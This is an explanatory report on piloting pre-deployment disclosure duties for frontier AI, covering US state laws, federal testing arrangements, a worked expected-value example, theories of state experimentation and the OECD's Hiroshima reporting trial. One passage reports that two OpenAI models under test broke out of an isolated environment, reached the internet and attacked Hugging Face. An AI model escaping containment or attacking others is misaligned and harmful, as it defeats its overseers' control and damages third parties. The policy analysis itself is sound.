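# Piloting pre-deployment disclosure duties for frontier AI before national rules

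## What a pre-deployment disclosure duty is, and what it means to pilot one

A pre-deployment disclosure duty legally requires the company that builds an artificial intelligence (AI) model to share specified information about it by the time anyone outside the company can use it. The company may have to publish the information or report it to a government authority. Recent laws and bills of this kind concern frontier models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time. A pilot applies such a duty for a limited time, or to a limited group of developers, to learn whether and how to adopt it generally. Codification, which may follow, means writing the duty into generally binding national law.

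### Frontier models and the people who know about them

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made an early and detailed case for such duties. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though being listed did not commit each of them to every claim. The paper defines frontier models as highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a new chemical weapon. The definition includes "could" because many of the proposed precautions have to start before anyone knows whether a given model is dangerous. The paper concedes that this makes it a poor legal test. A statute needs something a company can measure, so the paper suggests starting with the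 amount of computation used in training, and cites 10^26 operations as one estimate of a suitable level. US state laws now use that threshold. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, also uses it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

The case for acting before release is that a release is hard to undo. Dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, users find ways around safeguards, and models spread. When Meta announced its language model LLaMA in February 2023, it gave the trained model only to researchers who applied for it. Within a week, according to Anderljung and colleagues, users had posted it on several websites.

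The developer holds the information that matters at this stage. Chatbot users see a model's answers, but not which dangerous abilities the company tested for, what the testers found before engineers added safeguards, or how the model behaved when staff used it internally. Regulators start from much the same position, because the government can test only what the company hands over before a model is released. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) contrasts this with car safety, where a US federal agency runs the crash tests itself and publishes the data. The developer's own knowledge also has gaps, since nobody can test for every task a general-purpose model might perform. Users have repeatedly found abilities that surprised the builders, for instance by asking a model to reason step by step. A disclosure duty can therefore reveal only what the developer has looked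 for and found.

Anderljung and colleagues listed four ways for a regulator to learn about frontier AI development: a framework for voluntary disclosure, mandatory disclosure and reporting, audits, and whistleblower protection. As a model for mandatory disclosure, they pointed to US securities law, which has required companies to file regular financial reports since 1934, but they also cited work on the shortcomings of mandatory disclosure. They warned that rules adopted too early could become hard to change. They separately proposed that developers pilot safety practices, which could become best practice and later national standards. Piloting a legal duty to disclose would combine this proposal with mandatory disclosure, which the paper did not do.

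### From the end of training to public release

Suppose a company finishes training a model in March and plans to release it to the public at the end of June. It should already have a safety framework, a document that sets out how it assesses and limits severe risks across all its models. The *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, which the AI company Anthropic put forward for legislators, would require a developer to have such a framework before deployment, name a corporate officer responsible for it, and confirm separately that it had put the framework into practice. California's law, SB 53, requires developers to review the framework every year and, if they make a material change, to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). The framework is public and describes the company's general method, but it contains no results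 for the model trained in March.

The company gets those results in April, when it tests the model for dangerous abilities. It could keep them to itself, send them to an authority, or let outsiders check them. In November 2026 OpenAI chose the third option for some of its work, signing agreements with the independent evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes access to internal models, source code, training data and researchers. Such access can reveal more than most documents could, but the developer grants it and may limit or end it.

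In May the government may get access to the model. Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told federal agencies to design a voluntary procedure with two steps. The director of the National Security Agency first uses a classified test of cyber capabilities to decide whether the model counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, a participating developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. This form of disclosure lets the testers judge the model themselves instead of relying on the company's summary. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the procedure could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declines to take part, the criteria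 are too narrow, or the window is too short.

At the end of June the model goes public and its transparency report falls due. The report covers that one model, and companies often call it a system card. Anthropic's proposal would have it summarise the tests, their results and the safeguards that the framework required. California requires the developer to post the report before making a new frontier model available to third parties, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *California enacts SB 53 creating new requirements for developers*. On that wording, the report may be due when trusted partners get access, some weeks before the public launch. Either way, the public can receive the report on the day the model becomes usable, too late for an outside reader to influence the decision to release it. The duty can affect that decision only if the company takes into account beforehand that it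 will have to publish.

After June, the developer has a different kind of duty, which is to report specified dangerous incidents to an authority within a fixed time. These reports are not pre-deployment disclosure when the model is already on the market, although the same statutes tend to contain both duties.

### Publication, reporting and approval

California uses both channels. Developers publish frameworks and transparency reports on their websites and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to an analysis prepared for the California Legislature. The division reflects a trade-off, because anyone can read, compare and criticise a published document, but a company will therefore leave out whatever would help a competitor or an attacker. Anthropic's proposal would permit such omissions for trade secrets, confidential business information and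 matters of public safety or model security, if the developer briefly identifies and justifies each one. Readers would then know that something was missing and the reason given, but could not check whether the reason was good.

A confidential report can contain more than a public one, but someone has to keep that information secret. Anderljung and colleagues advised governments to require only information that is clearly necessary, set rules for how long they keep it, and show it to few officials. The Congressional Research Service adds that sensitive model details held in federal systems could attract malicious actors.

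The other cost of confidentiality falls on the public, which may end up with nothing to read. Earlier agreements gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards agency, access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, and the Congressional Research Service notes that they provided for no public transparency about the testing. The procedure under the 2026 order has gone the same way so far. The government finalised it in August and had still not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared the following month. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that one official both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. CAISI, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which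 tests frontier models by agreement with developers, has meanwhile stopped publishing its research, the Associated Press reported in November 2026. (The government recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.)

Neither channel gives anyone the power to stop a release. A developer that truthfully publishes an alarming test result has complied with the disclosure duty and may release the model the same day. Anderljung and colleagues discussed licensing as a stronger option, under which a developer would have to show that it met safety standards before release, much as a drug company must before selling a medicine. They thought licensing was warranted only for the highest-risk activities and potentially excessive for the models of 2023. By its express terms, the 2026 order does not authorise any mandatory licensing or preclearance.

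A government that halts a model uses a power separate from the disclosure duty. For example, the Congressional Research Service lists among the administration's "other approaches" a requirement that Anthropic suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Any effect of disclosure comes from how its readers respond. A customer may hold off on using the model, or a prosecutor may compare the company's promises with its conduct.

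### What makes a duty a pilot

Several familiar instruments look like pilots because they too are partial or temporary.

| Instrument | What it is | How it differs from a pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | A promise by developers that no law obliges them to make | It creates no legal duty, so it cannot show how developers respond to one |
| Phase-in | A duty that takes effect in stages, by date or by group | The legislature has already decided to adopt the duty; only the start varies |
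| Sunset clause | A provision that ends a rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it | It forces a new decision but need not produce any evidence for it |
| Regulatory sandbox | A supervised setting in which firms test products, often with temporary relief from some rules | It usually relaxes existing duties, whereas a disclosure pilot adds one |

The White House accord on AI, which leading developers signed in September 2026, sets deadlines like those in a law being phased in, but the companies have no legal duty to meet them. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies are to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. Voluntary commitments like these can show whether a task is feasible for a willing company, but not what an unwilling company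 would do if compelled.

A sunset clause can be attached to almost any law, including one that bars state regulation. A draft federal bill of June 2026 would have displaced state laws on AI development for three years (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). Three years might be plenty of time for a trial, but an end date alone doesn't commit anyone to collecting data in the meantime. Without that data, a legislature has to decide on much the same grounds as before when the date arrives.

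People often use "sandbox" for any regulatory experiment, and engineers use it for an isolated environment for testing software. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (Buscemi, Simonetto et al., 2025) traces the regulatory kind to the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which in 2016 let financial firms try new products under supervision with temporary relief from certain requirements. More than 70 jurisdictions had followed by the early 2020s. The European Union's AI Act obliges every member state to set up at least one sandbox for AI, and participation is voluntary. Firms have a reason to enter a sandbox because they receive guidance and sometimes an exemption, whereas a disclosure pilot brings them extra paperwork and exposure. The pilot's organisers must therefore either compel a group of developers to take part or offer some other inducement, and developers who accept may differ from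 those who would not. Regulators are supposed to learn from both sandboxes and pilots.

Given that aim, a state law that requires disclosure from frontier developers but has no end date and provides for no evaluation is not a pilot, even though it applies in only one state and politicians often speak of such laws as experiments. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator, called the states "laboratories of democracy" and said that they give federal lawmakers examples to build on. Governor Gavin Newsom described California's law as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Calling the law a blueprint implies that its design is already sound enough to copy, whereas a pilot would test whether it is.

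A narrow scope also does not make a law a pilot. A California Assembly committee analysis records that the framework requirement applies only to large frontier developers, and that frontier developers making less than $500 million face a lighter transparency report. The California Legislature gave risk as its reason for this scope, and did not choose it to compare large developers with the rest. It wrote in *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies may become dangerous in future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

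The state law in the example is therefore an ordinary statute from which others may learn, not a pilot. In a pilot, someone records how developers behaved before the duty began and says in advance which results would count for or against keeping it. Without an evaluation plan, researchers have to reconstruct that earlier behavior from whatever companies happened to publish. They may still learn a good deal, and such laws currently supply much of the available evidence on binding duties.

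### Harm before any deployment

The discussion so far has treated deployment as a clear event, the moment when a developer makes a model available outside the company. Anderljung and colleagues doubted this in 2023. Companies use models internally and test them with small groups before wide release, thieves can steal an unreleased model, and a developer may keep a model in-house permanently and sell only its outputs.

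In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing in an isolated environment, one of them unreleased, broke out, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. No transparency report was due for the second model because it had not been released. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, alleging a public nuisance and a violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law, as described in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He also alleged that the true extent of the violations is unknown because of OpenAI's lack of transparency, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that it has published detailed technical and independent reports and that every major laboratory has identified the same challenge. No court has ruled on the claims, but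 the incident shows that a duty triggered only by release can come too late.

Some rules already apply before a model's release. According to DLA Piper, California requires the safety framework to cover catastrophic risk from a model's internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. Federal agencies have issued ten practices for incidents during training and evaluation, including notifying the government, but these are voluntary, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. In the imagined case above, the relevant period runs from March to June, when the company's own staff may be the model's only users.

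### The position in December 2026

In early December 2026, the United States had state disclosure laws and voluntary federal arrangements, but no comprehensive federal statute. The FRONTIER Act was being revised so that it would not preempt stricter state laws. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) expected that the states might move faster than Congress, where Democrats had just won majorities in both houses. At the panel Keith covered on December 1, neither Fiefia nor the privacy advocate Alan Butler expected a comprehensive law within a year. Industry representative Matt Schruers expected some federal movement but questioned how comprehensive it would be.

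## Theory: when testing first is worth the delay

If Congress passes no comprehensive law for another year, it could learn from a trial in the meantime, provided someone runs one. A legislature that could pass a disclosure duty now needs a reason other than deadlock to test it first. The argument for testing has four premises: nobody yet knows which design works, a trial can show this in time, a bad national rule is hard to undo, and the delay does less harm than the error it may prevent.

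### What the argument assumes

Lawmakers have to decide which developers to cover, how much detail to demand, what companies may leave out and who checks the rest. Existing proposals have much in common, but that is weak evidence that their design works. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compared six state bills with the EU's code of practice, a set of international company commitments and Anthropic's proposal. All nine include a safety framework, its publication in some form, risk assessment and risk mitigation. The bills may have converged on what companies would accept, since CSIS also found that the heaviest state proposals failed while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. The bills also still differ on some important points. Illinois requires evaluations by outsiders, whereas California only asks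 developers to say whether they used any.

Even a well-run trial may not settle which design works, because it can rule out bad designs more reliably than it can confirm good ones. Disclosure duties aim to prevent rare disasters, so a year without a disaster would prove little about any design. AI also still lacks a rigorous science of evaluation, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) wrote at Governor Newsom's request. But a trial can measure what happens at every release: whether the report arrives on time, whether outsiders can use its results, and whether any official acts on it. A design that fails on all these counts probably won't prevent a disaster, though one that passes might not either.

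Bommasani and colleagues argue from the early history of the internet that first choices about governance can shape a system for a long time, which supports the claim that a national rule is hard to undo. In *Learning Through Policy Variation*, Listokin (2008) argues instead that policies are more reversible than people tend to think, and that the main obstacle to reversing them is sunk costs rather than political inertia or the risk of catastrophe. A disclosure duty seems to have few sunk costs, since a company could stop writing reports the day after Congress repealed it. But nobody can withdraw a dangerous technical detail once it is public, and auditors and consultants who had built a business on the rule would have a reason to defend it.

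The premise about delay is the hardest to assess. Bommasani and colleagues warn that powerful AI without proper safeguards could cause severe and possibly irreversible harm, and a developer might release the most dangerous model of the decade during the trial. Defenders of piloting can reply that a disclosure duty doesn't stop a release, so the delay forgoes only the protection the duty would have added to existing state laws and voluntary testing. The amount of protection depends on how well the design works, which the trial is meant to find out, so anyone who is sure that the delay would be disastrous must already be fairly sure that the design is good.

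### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to show how the premises interact. Suppose Congress is considering one design for a disclosure duty that would last five years, and that having no duty is worth zero. With probability 0.6 the design is good and worth 100 a year after costs, because customers and officials use the reports to catch weak safeguards. With probability 0.4 it is bad and loses 50 a year, because companies pay lawyers to write empty documents that reassure people who ought to worry.

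| What Congress does | Calculation | Expected value over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Codifies at once, irrevocably | 5 × (0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 50) | 200 |
| Runs a perfect one-year pilot, then decides | 4 × 0.6 × 100 | 240 |
| Runs a perfect two-year pilot, then decides | 3 × 0.6 × 100 | 180 |
| Runs a one-year pilot that is right 80% of the time | 4 × (0.6 × 0.8 × 100 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 50) | 176 |
| Codifies at once, repeals after one year if the design proves bad | 40 + 4 × 0.6 × 100 | 280 |

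Codifying the duties immediately is worth 40 in an average year. A one-year pilot gives up that 40, since the example assumes that a pilot is worth nothing while it runs. In return, Congress avoids a 0.4 chance of losing 50 a year for the remaining four years, an expected loss of 80, so the pilot comes out 40 ahead. A second year of testing doubles the forgone benefit to 80 and reduces the avoided loss to 60, because a bad law could then do damage for only three years. A 20-month pilot would break even.

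Errors also reduce a pilot's value. Out of 100 cases, the pilot that is right 80% of the time lets a bad design through in 8 and leads Congress to reject a good one in 12. Those rejections account for most of the loss, because each gives up four years at 100. With these numbers, a one-year pilot has to be right at least 87.5% of the time to match immediate codification, which is a demanding standard for a trial with a handful of developers and no agreed measure of success.

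If legislators were already more than about 71% confident that the design was good, even a perfect one-year pilot would not be worth the delay. People who call for a trial and people who call for a law may therefore agree about how trials work and differ only in what they expect of the design.

### If Congress can change its mind

The best result in the table, 280, comes from passing the law at once and repealing it if it fails. The law yields an average of 40 in its first year, and after that Congress does exactly what it would have done after a perfect pilot. In this example, piloting first is better only if the law cannot be reversed, and even then the pilot has to be quick and accurate.

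Listokin argues that lawmakers should be willing to try uncertain policies if they are reversible, even some with a lower average payoff than the safe choice. A policy that turns out badly does harm only until the legislature changes it, while one that turns out well can stay in place indefinitely. He contrasts this with the tradition of Edmund Burke, who wanted reform to proceed in small steps so that "the effect of each step is watched". Listokin thinks Burke's caution is right when a policy is irreversible. Economists call this the "real options" approach, in which waiting keeps a choice open and an irrevocable decision destroys its value.

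Actual laws fall between the irrevocable law and the one Congress is certain to repeal if the design is bad. If Congress had only a 50% chance of repealing a bad design after the first year, the revisable law would be worth 240, the same as the perfect pilot. Anything that makes a timely second look more likely strengthens the case for legislating first, which is why Listokin recommends sunset clauses.

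Inertia also weakens the case for a pilot. If Congress finds it hard to repeal a law that failed, it may find it just as hard to codify a pilot that succeeded. The pilot is worth 240 only if a good result always leads to prompt codification. If that happened less than five times in six, the pilot would be worth less than codifying at once and irrevocably. The important practical difference may be that a pilot lapses when Congress does nothing, while an ordinary law continues.

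The 280 also assumes that Congress would learn as much from a year under the law as from a year-long pilot. It might learn less, because a law that covers every developer from the same day leaves no comparison group. But the evidence from the revisable law could be wrong one time in eight and the law would still match the perfect pilot, because it produces some benefit in the meantime. Even that level of accuracy would require legislators to build data collection into the statute.

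### The evidence dilemma

In practice, nobody can give legislators the probabilities. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes their position as an "evidence dilemma". Responding too early may entrench policies that don't work, while waiting for better evidence may leave society exposed to serious risks. In the worked example, the first mistake is the bad law that nobody can repeal, and the second is the value lost while the pilot runs.

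Bommasani and colleagues had already proposed a way to ease the problem in 2025. Under what they call evidence-generating policy, a government adopts a rule partly to learn from it. Ziosi and colleagues present California's SB 53 as such a rule. Because companies hold much of the technical expertise, the law lets them design their own risk management but makes them disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies then check the companies' claims. Ziosi and colleagues hope that California's experience can inform federal policy.

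This idea changes the pilot's first-year value in the example. A pilot of a disclosure duty produces immediately useful reports from the first release it covers, whereas a pilot of a new tax may yield little until it ends. If those reports were worth 20 in the first year, half of what the full law would deliver, the value of the perfect one-year pilot would rise from 240 to 260. A pilot that covered every developer, revealed as much as the revisable law and lapsed only if the design proved bad would give the same result as that law.

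However, evidence about AI is different from evidence about the duty's effects. A transparency report can show that a model helped testers find software flaws, but not what the company would have published without the law, or whether it delayed a release because it would have to publish. Learning those things requires comparing developers with and without the duty, or the same developers before and after it took effect. SB 53 could therefore produce evidence about AI risk and still leave Congress unsure whether to copy the law.

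The companies also know that legislators may use today's disclosures to write tomorrow's rules, which gives them a reason to disclose as little as the law allows. Carnegie proposes verification to address this, but acknowledges that California still needs to strengthen its evaluation system and ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Without those checks, a disclosure duty may mostly show what companies are willing to write down.

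Bommasani and colleagues think governments should not wait for observed harm. They count modeling, simulations, adversarial testing and the history of other industries as evidence, and note that medicine can insist on randomised trials because its scientific foundations are stronger. Accepting these other kinds of evidence weakens the claim that only a pilot can reveal the right design. A careful reader of the bill can also find some flaws, such as a deadline that falls after the release it is meant to inform.

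### How long a result stays useful

The example assumes that the design stays useful for five years. Faster change in AI would shorten that period and leave less time to use the pilot's results. If the design stayed useful for three years, the perfect one-year pilot and immediate codification would both be worth 120. With two years, the pilot would be worth 60 and immediate codification 80.

The events of 2026 suggest that some of a pilot's lessons will quickly become outdated. As of March 2025, Bommasani and colleagues listed Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 among the most capable models. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Mythos model only a restricted release. According to CSIS, Mythos could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities in major operating systems on its own. The White House briefly considered reviewing the most capable models before deployment, then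 settled on the voluntary procedure in June. In July, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. The events from April to July would have happened partway through a one-year pilot that began when Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, so its designers would have chosen their questions before most of the events that legislators now ask about.

These dates are only a rough guide to speed. The figure of thousands of vulnerabilities is a reported one, and any such count depends on how much software the model searched and who confirmed the results. A few striking events don't establish a growth rate, and a quiet year could follow. Ziosi and colleagues describe "profound uncertainty over the trajectory and pace" of AI development. They also raise the possibility that AI systems will fully automate AI research and sharply speed up progress, in which case even a short trial might finish too late.

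Some parts of a disclosure duty probably become outdated faster than others. A list of required tests could be out of date within a year, because new models have abilities that its drafters did not consider. Whether companies meet deadlines, overuse trade-secret exemptions or write reports that officials can understand depends more on incentives and staffing, which change slowly. A pilot is better suited to these institutional questions. Legislators could let an agency update the technical details. Bommasani and colleagues recommend this for the thresholds that decide which developers a law covers, and would let officials change what is measured as well as the number.

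Rapid change is also a reason not to make disclosure rules permanent, since a rule that is good in its first year may be bad by its third. Fast progress strengthens the case for a law that Congress can revise, but it strengthens the case for a pilot only if the pilot is short.

### States as laboratories

While Congress hesitates, states may test policies themselves. The classic statement of this hope is Justice Brandeis's dissent in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932). The Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that required anyone who wanted to manufacture ice for sale to get a certificate first. Brandeis wrote that one brave state could, if its people wished, act as a "laboratory" for new social and economic policies "without risk to the rest of the country".

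Brandeis was telling his fellow judges not to forbid experiments. He thought both the states and the nation needed the power to experiment, but he did not claim that states left to themselves would run enough experiments or the right ones. Later writers often read that claim into the passage. CSIS, for example, describes the states as laboratories for frontier AI law because they have tried several approaches and some have passed. That is useful evidence about which bills can pass, but Brandeis meant the experiments to show which policies work.

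His assurance about risk also fits frontier AI poorly. An Oklahoma ice law mainly affected people who bought and sold ice in Oklahoma. A company that publishes a transparency report because of California law publishes it to the whole world, and would have little reason to prepare a different version for Texas. Other states benefit without passing a law of their own, but the California law may also delay useful products for their residents. An evaluator comparing California with a state that has no such law may find the same company behaving identically in both.

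### Why states may experiment too little

Economists have asked whether states have good reasons to test new policies. Rose-Ackerman (1980), in *Risk Taking and Reelection*, began the formal work. Later authors usually credit her with the free-rider problem. A state that tries a new policy suffers the consequences if it fails, but other states can copy it if it succeeds, so each prefers to let another go first. Strumpf (2002), in *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?*, reads her model more narrowly. He says that politicians in it are rewarded for doing better than their neighbors but cannot respond strategically to one another.

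Strumpf added that strategic response in a model where two regions choose between a familiar policy and an uncertain one, and each learns from the other's results. The more alike the regions are, the more each can learn from the other's experiment, and the more tempted each is to wait for it. When they are sufficiently alike, a central government would experiment more than they do because it would count the benefit to both. Having more regions also tends to make the central government the one that experiments more, but the regions may experiment more when there are several new policies to choose from, since each may learn more by trying something different.

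States do copy each other's laws. Strumpf recounts that ten states adopted California's Fair Trade Law of 1931 word for word, including two serious typographical errors. This only partly supports the free-rider theory, because a state that copied the errors may not have waited to see whether the law worked.

Strumpf assumed that a central government has to apply one policy everywhere, but Cai and Treisman (2007), in *Political decentralization and policy experimentation*, point out that centralised countries often test policies in selected places. They cite a 2003 survey that counted well over 100 British pilot schemes in five years. In their model, states usually experiment too little and central governments too much. A national politician needs to win only some of the districts, so he can place risky experiments in the others to gather information for his supporters. A Congress that chose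 which developers to include in a pilot might be similarly tempted to pick those with the fewest political allies.

### Why states may experiment too differently

In *Experimentation in Federal Systems*, Callander and Harstad (2013) asked which policies states would test, and how many. In their model, two states each have a favorite point on a policy scale, which could run from light to heavy disclosure. Each state picks a policy on the scale, then decides whether to pay for an experiment that may make that policy work better. After both see the results, each state can keep its own policy or switch to its neighbor's, but the further the neighbor's policy is from a state's favorite point, the less that state likes it.

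The two states would do best together if each tested a policy slightly closer to the other's preferences, so that either could easily adopt the other's policy if it succeeded. But a state that makes its experiment useful to its neighbor gives the neighbor a reason to skip its own. Similar states therefore move their policies apart, past the point their own citizens like best, until each would rather experiment than wait. If the states are very similar, the move required is too large to be worthwhile, and only one of them experiments. The published version, Callander and Harstad (2015), has the same central result, that states choose policies that keep others from learning from them.

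The prospect of a later national rule changes this calculation. In the model, a national median voter eventually imposes one state's policy on both, picking the successful one if only one has succeeded. A state that doesn't experiment now risks having to adopt its neighbor's failed policy. States compete to have their own policy chosen, which Callander and Harstad call a policy tournament. In an account published by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2015), Callander describes the authority this requires as a "clumsy central government" that cannot dictate much but can push the states in the same direction.

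In the paper's numerical example, an experiment has a one-in-three chance of success and costs a quarter of what success is worth. If the states' favorite policies are 0.3 apart on the scale, the paper's equations imply that they should test policies about 0.17 apart. Left alone, they test policies about 0.83 apart. If they expect harmonisation, the gap shrinks to about 0.56, which is a clear improvement but still far too wide.

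Harmonisation also has a drawback, since it may force a state to give up a policy that works. Callander and Harstad find that it can be worthwhile only if an experiment has less than a 50% chance of success and the states are similar enough. In their numerical example, the states' preferred policies must be less than 0.35 apart. The condition becomes stricter with more states. With ten states, decentralisation is always better if each experiment has at least a 10% chance of success, because some state will probably find a good policy anyway.

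So far, frontier AI laws seem to vary less than the basic model predicts. Ziosi et al. report that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. An extension of the model offers one explanation: if states benefit from having the same policy, their policies may converge without a central government, and if the benefit is large enough, national harmonisation becomes the better system. Lower compliance costs for developers could be such a benefit. But harmonisation improves the earlier experiments only if states expect the national rule to adopt a policy that one of them has tested. A federal law that displaced state rules without adopting any of them would remove the reward of having a state's policy become the national one.

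## Trial rounds with volunteer developers

Trials of AI reporting have so far relied on developers who agreed to take part, whereas in the models of state experimentation a government can simply decide to run a trial. The best-documented trial was run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a policy forum of mostly wealthy countries. In the summer of 2024, it tested a questionnaire on how organisations manage the risks of advanced AI. It then launched a revised form, published the completed reports, and later revised the form again. Nobody had to answer, so the trial tested a form and not a legal duty, but outsiders can follow it from the first draft to the second edition.

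### The OECD's seven-week pilot

The G7 group of large industrial democracies launched the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023 and adopted a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI later that year. The code lists 11 actions, including identifying and reducing risks, reporting publicly and helping users recognise AI-generated content. The G7 then asked the OECD for a way to monitor whether organisations followed the code. When it announced the pilot, the OECD (2024) said a common form could make information from different developers easier to compare and simplify reporting for those working in several countries.

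Some of the companies that later reported helped shape the form. *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) lists 17 contributors to the form, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Their help probably made the questions easier to answer, but it may also have kept out questions that developers did not want to answer.

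Sources disagree about when the pilot began. The OECD's call for participants gives 19 July 2024, which is the safest date because the OECD ran the survey. The Italian G7 presidency's summary, in the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), gives 9 July, which may be a typing error for 19 July. *Opened consultation on the application of Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, an entry in the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, gives 22 July. The pilot closed on 6 September, seven weeks after the OECD's start date.

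Twenty organisations responded, from six European countries, the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. According to the OECD's *Towards a Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process Code of Conduct Reporting Framework* (2024), they ranged from large technology companies and start-ups to universities and consultancies that audit AI systems. The OECD kept their answers confidential to encourage candour, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the 20 built frontier models, or whether a given complaint came from a developer or a consultancy.

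Participants liked the form's broad coverage and close fit with the code, and several thought it could become an international standard, though the OECD counted this praise less carefully than the requests for changes.

### What the volunteers asked for and what they got

The OECD launched version 1.0 on 7 February 2025, five months after the pilot closed. The table compares the participants' requests with the form and rules that followed.

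| Request in the pilot | Organisations asking, of 20 | Version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Merge repetitive questions | 14 | 39 questions, some of which still overlapped |
| Allow bullet points and links | 13 | Reports could include links |
| Give clearer instructions, with word limits and examples | 12 | No page limit; reporters still wanted clearer guidance |
| Explain key terms | 9 | Reporters still wanted a shared glossary |
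| Align the form with other voluntary schemes | 6 | The OECD claimed alignment; reporters wanted more |
| Explain how the OECD would use and share answers | 6 | A clear rule that the OECD publishes every report in full |

The most common complaint was repetition, and version 1.0 only partly dealt with it. The risk management section of the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* begins with a question about how an organisation addresses risks and vulnerabilities across the AI lifecycle, and ends with one about how it addresses vulnerabilities, incidents, emerging risks and misuse across the same lifecycle. The count of 39 questions also understates the work, because one numbered question covers risk metrics, channels for reporting vulnerabilities and rewards for people who report them. An independent review, *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen,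 Kerry and colleagues, 2026), found that about a third of the reports referred readers back to the organisation's own earlier answers.

The request for links made the form easier to fill in but made some reports less useful. A third of the reports used links heavily, and some organisations linked to other documents instead of giving a substantive answer. Bogen and colleagues point out that this makes organisations hard to compare, and that a company can later change or delete the linked page. The OECD had invited developers to test the form, and a parallel test with customers or officials trying to use the completed reports might have caught the problem.

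Nine organisations had asked what terms such as "unreasonable risks" meant in the form. In the first question of version 1.0, each organisation gives its own definitions. Outsiders may well want to know these, but two companies can then report on "unreasonable risks" and mean different things. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, a summary of the first public reports, again lists a shared glossary among the improvements participants wanted.

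Alignment mattered because companies had already made similar promises elsewhere. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) counts nine signatories of the international Frontier AI Safety Commitments that had also signed the White House's 2023 voluntary commitments. Such a company might have to describe the same practice in three formats. The OECD's *How the G7's new AI reporting framework could shape the future* presented version 1.0 as aligned with several risk management systems, but participants in the first public round asked for stronger alignment.

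Participants also wanted graded levels of disclosure, such as a choice between publishing a full answer and letting the OECD use it only in aggregate results. Four worried about exposing confidential or commercially sensitive information. Under the rules of version 1.0, the OECD publishes submissions in full, although it may ask for additional information that stays private. An organisation must therefore either publish sensitive information or leave it out of its submission. Of all the requests, graded disclosure would have most changed what the public and the OECD each learn. The pilot could not show how it would affect the amount participants disclosed, because that would have required giving some participants the graded option and others only full publication, then comparing the two groups.

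### From 19 reports to version 2.0

Published counts of the reports differ, mostly because more arrived over time. The OECD published the first 19 in April 2025. Its announcement, *A milestone in international AI transparency*, lists 20 entries because Rakuten appears twice. A twentieth report had arrived by June, and the OECD's September analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, covers 20 organisations. Bogen and colleagues counted 24 by late November. The total had reached 25 by 4 May 2026, according to the Center for AI and Digital Policy's page *Hiroshima AI Process*.

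The OECD's later web page, *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, states that the 2025 analysis covered 25 reports. The analysis itself gives 20, so the page probably uses a later total. The 20 organisations in the analysis are not the same group as the 20 that answered the confidential pilot in 2024, though some may have taken part in both.

The best evidence on the burden of reporting comes from Ema and colleagues, who interviewed people at 11 of the first 19 reporting organisations, usually those who had drafted the answers. Some had mainly rearranged information their company had already published. Others had to collect new data, and several Japanese companies found it hard to coordinate the departments involved. Many interviewees did not understand why some questions were asked or how much detail to give. Many also thought the exercise helped their organisation by making departments compare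 what they were doing.

These findings describe the effort without giving hours or costs. They also come only from large companies, all 11 of which had at least 250 employees by the size categories that Bogen and colleagues list. None of the small or medium-sized organisations that reported in the first round gave an interview, although a fixed amount of paperwork would burden them most. This gap matters less for a law limited to the richest developers than for one that also covers start-ups.

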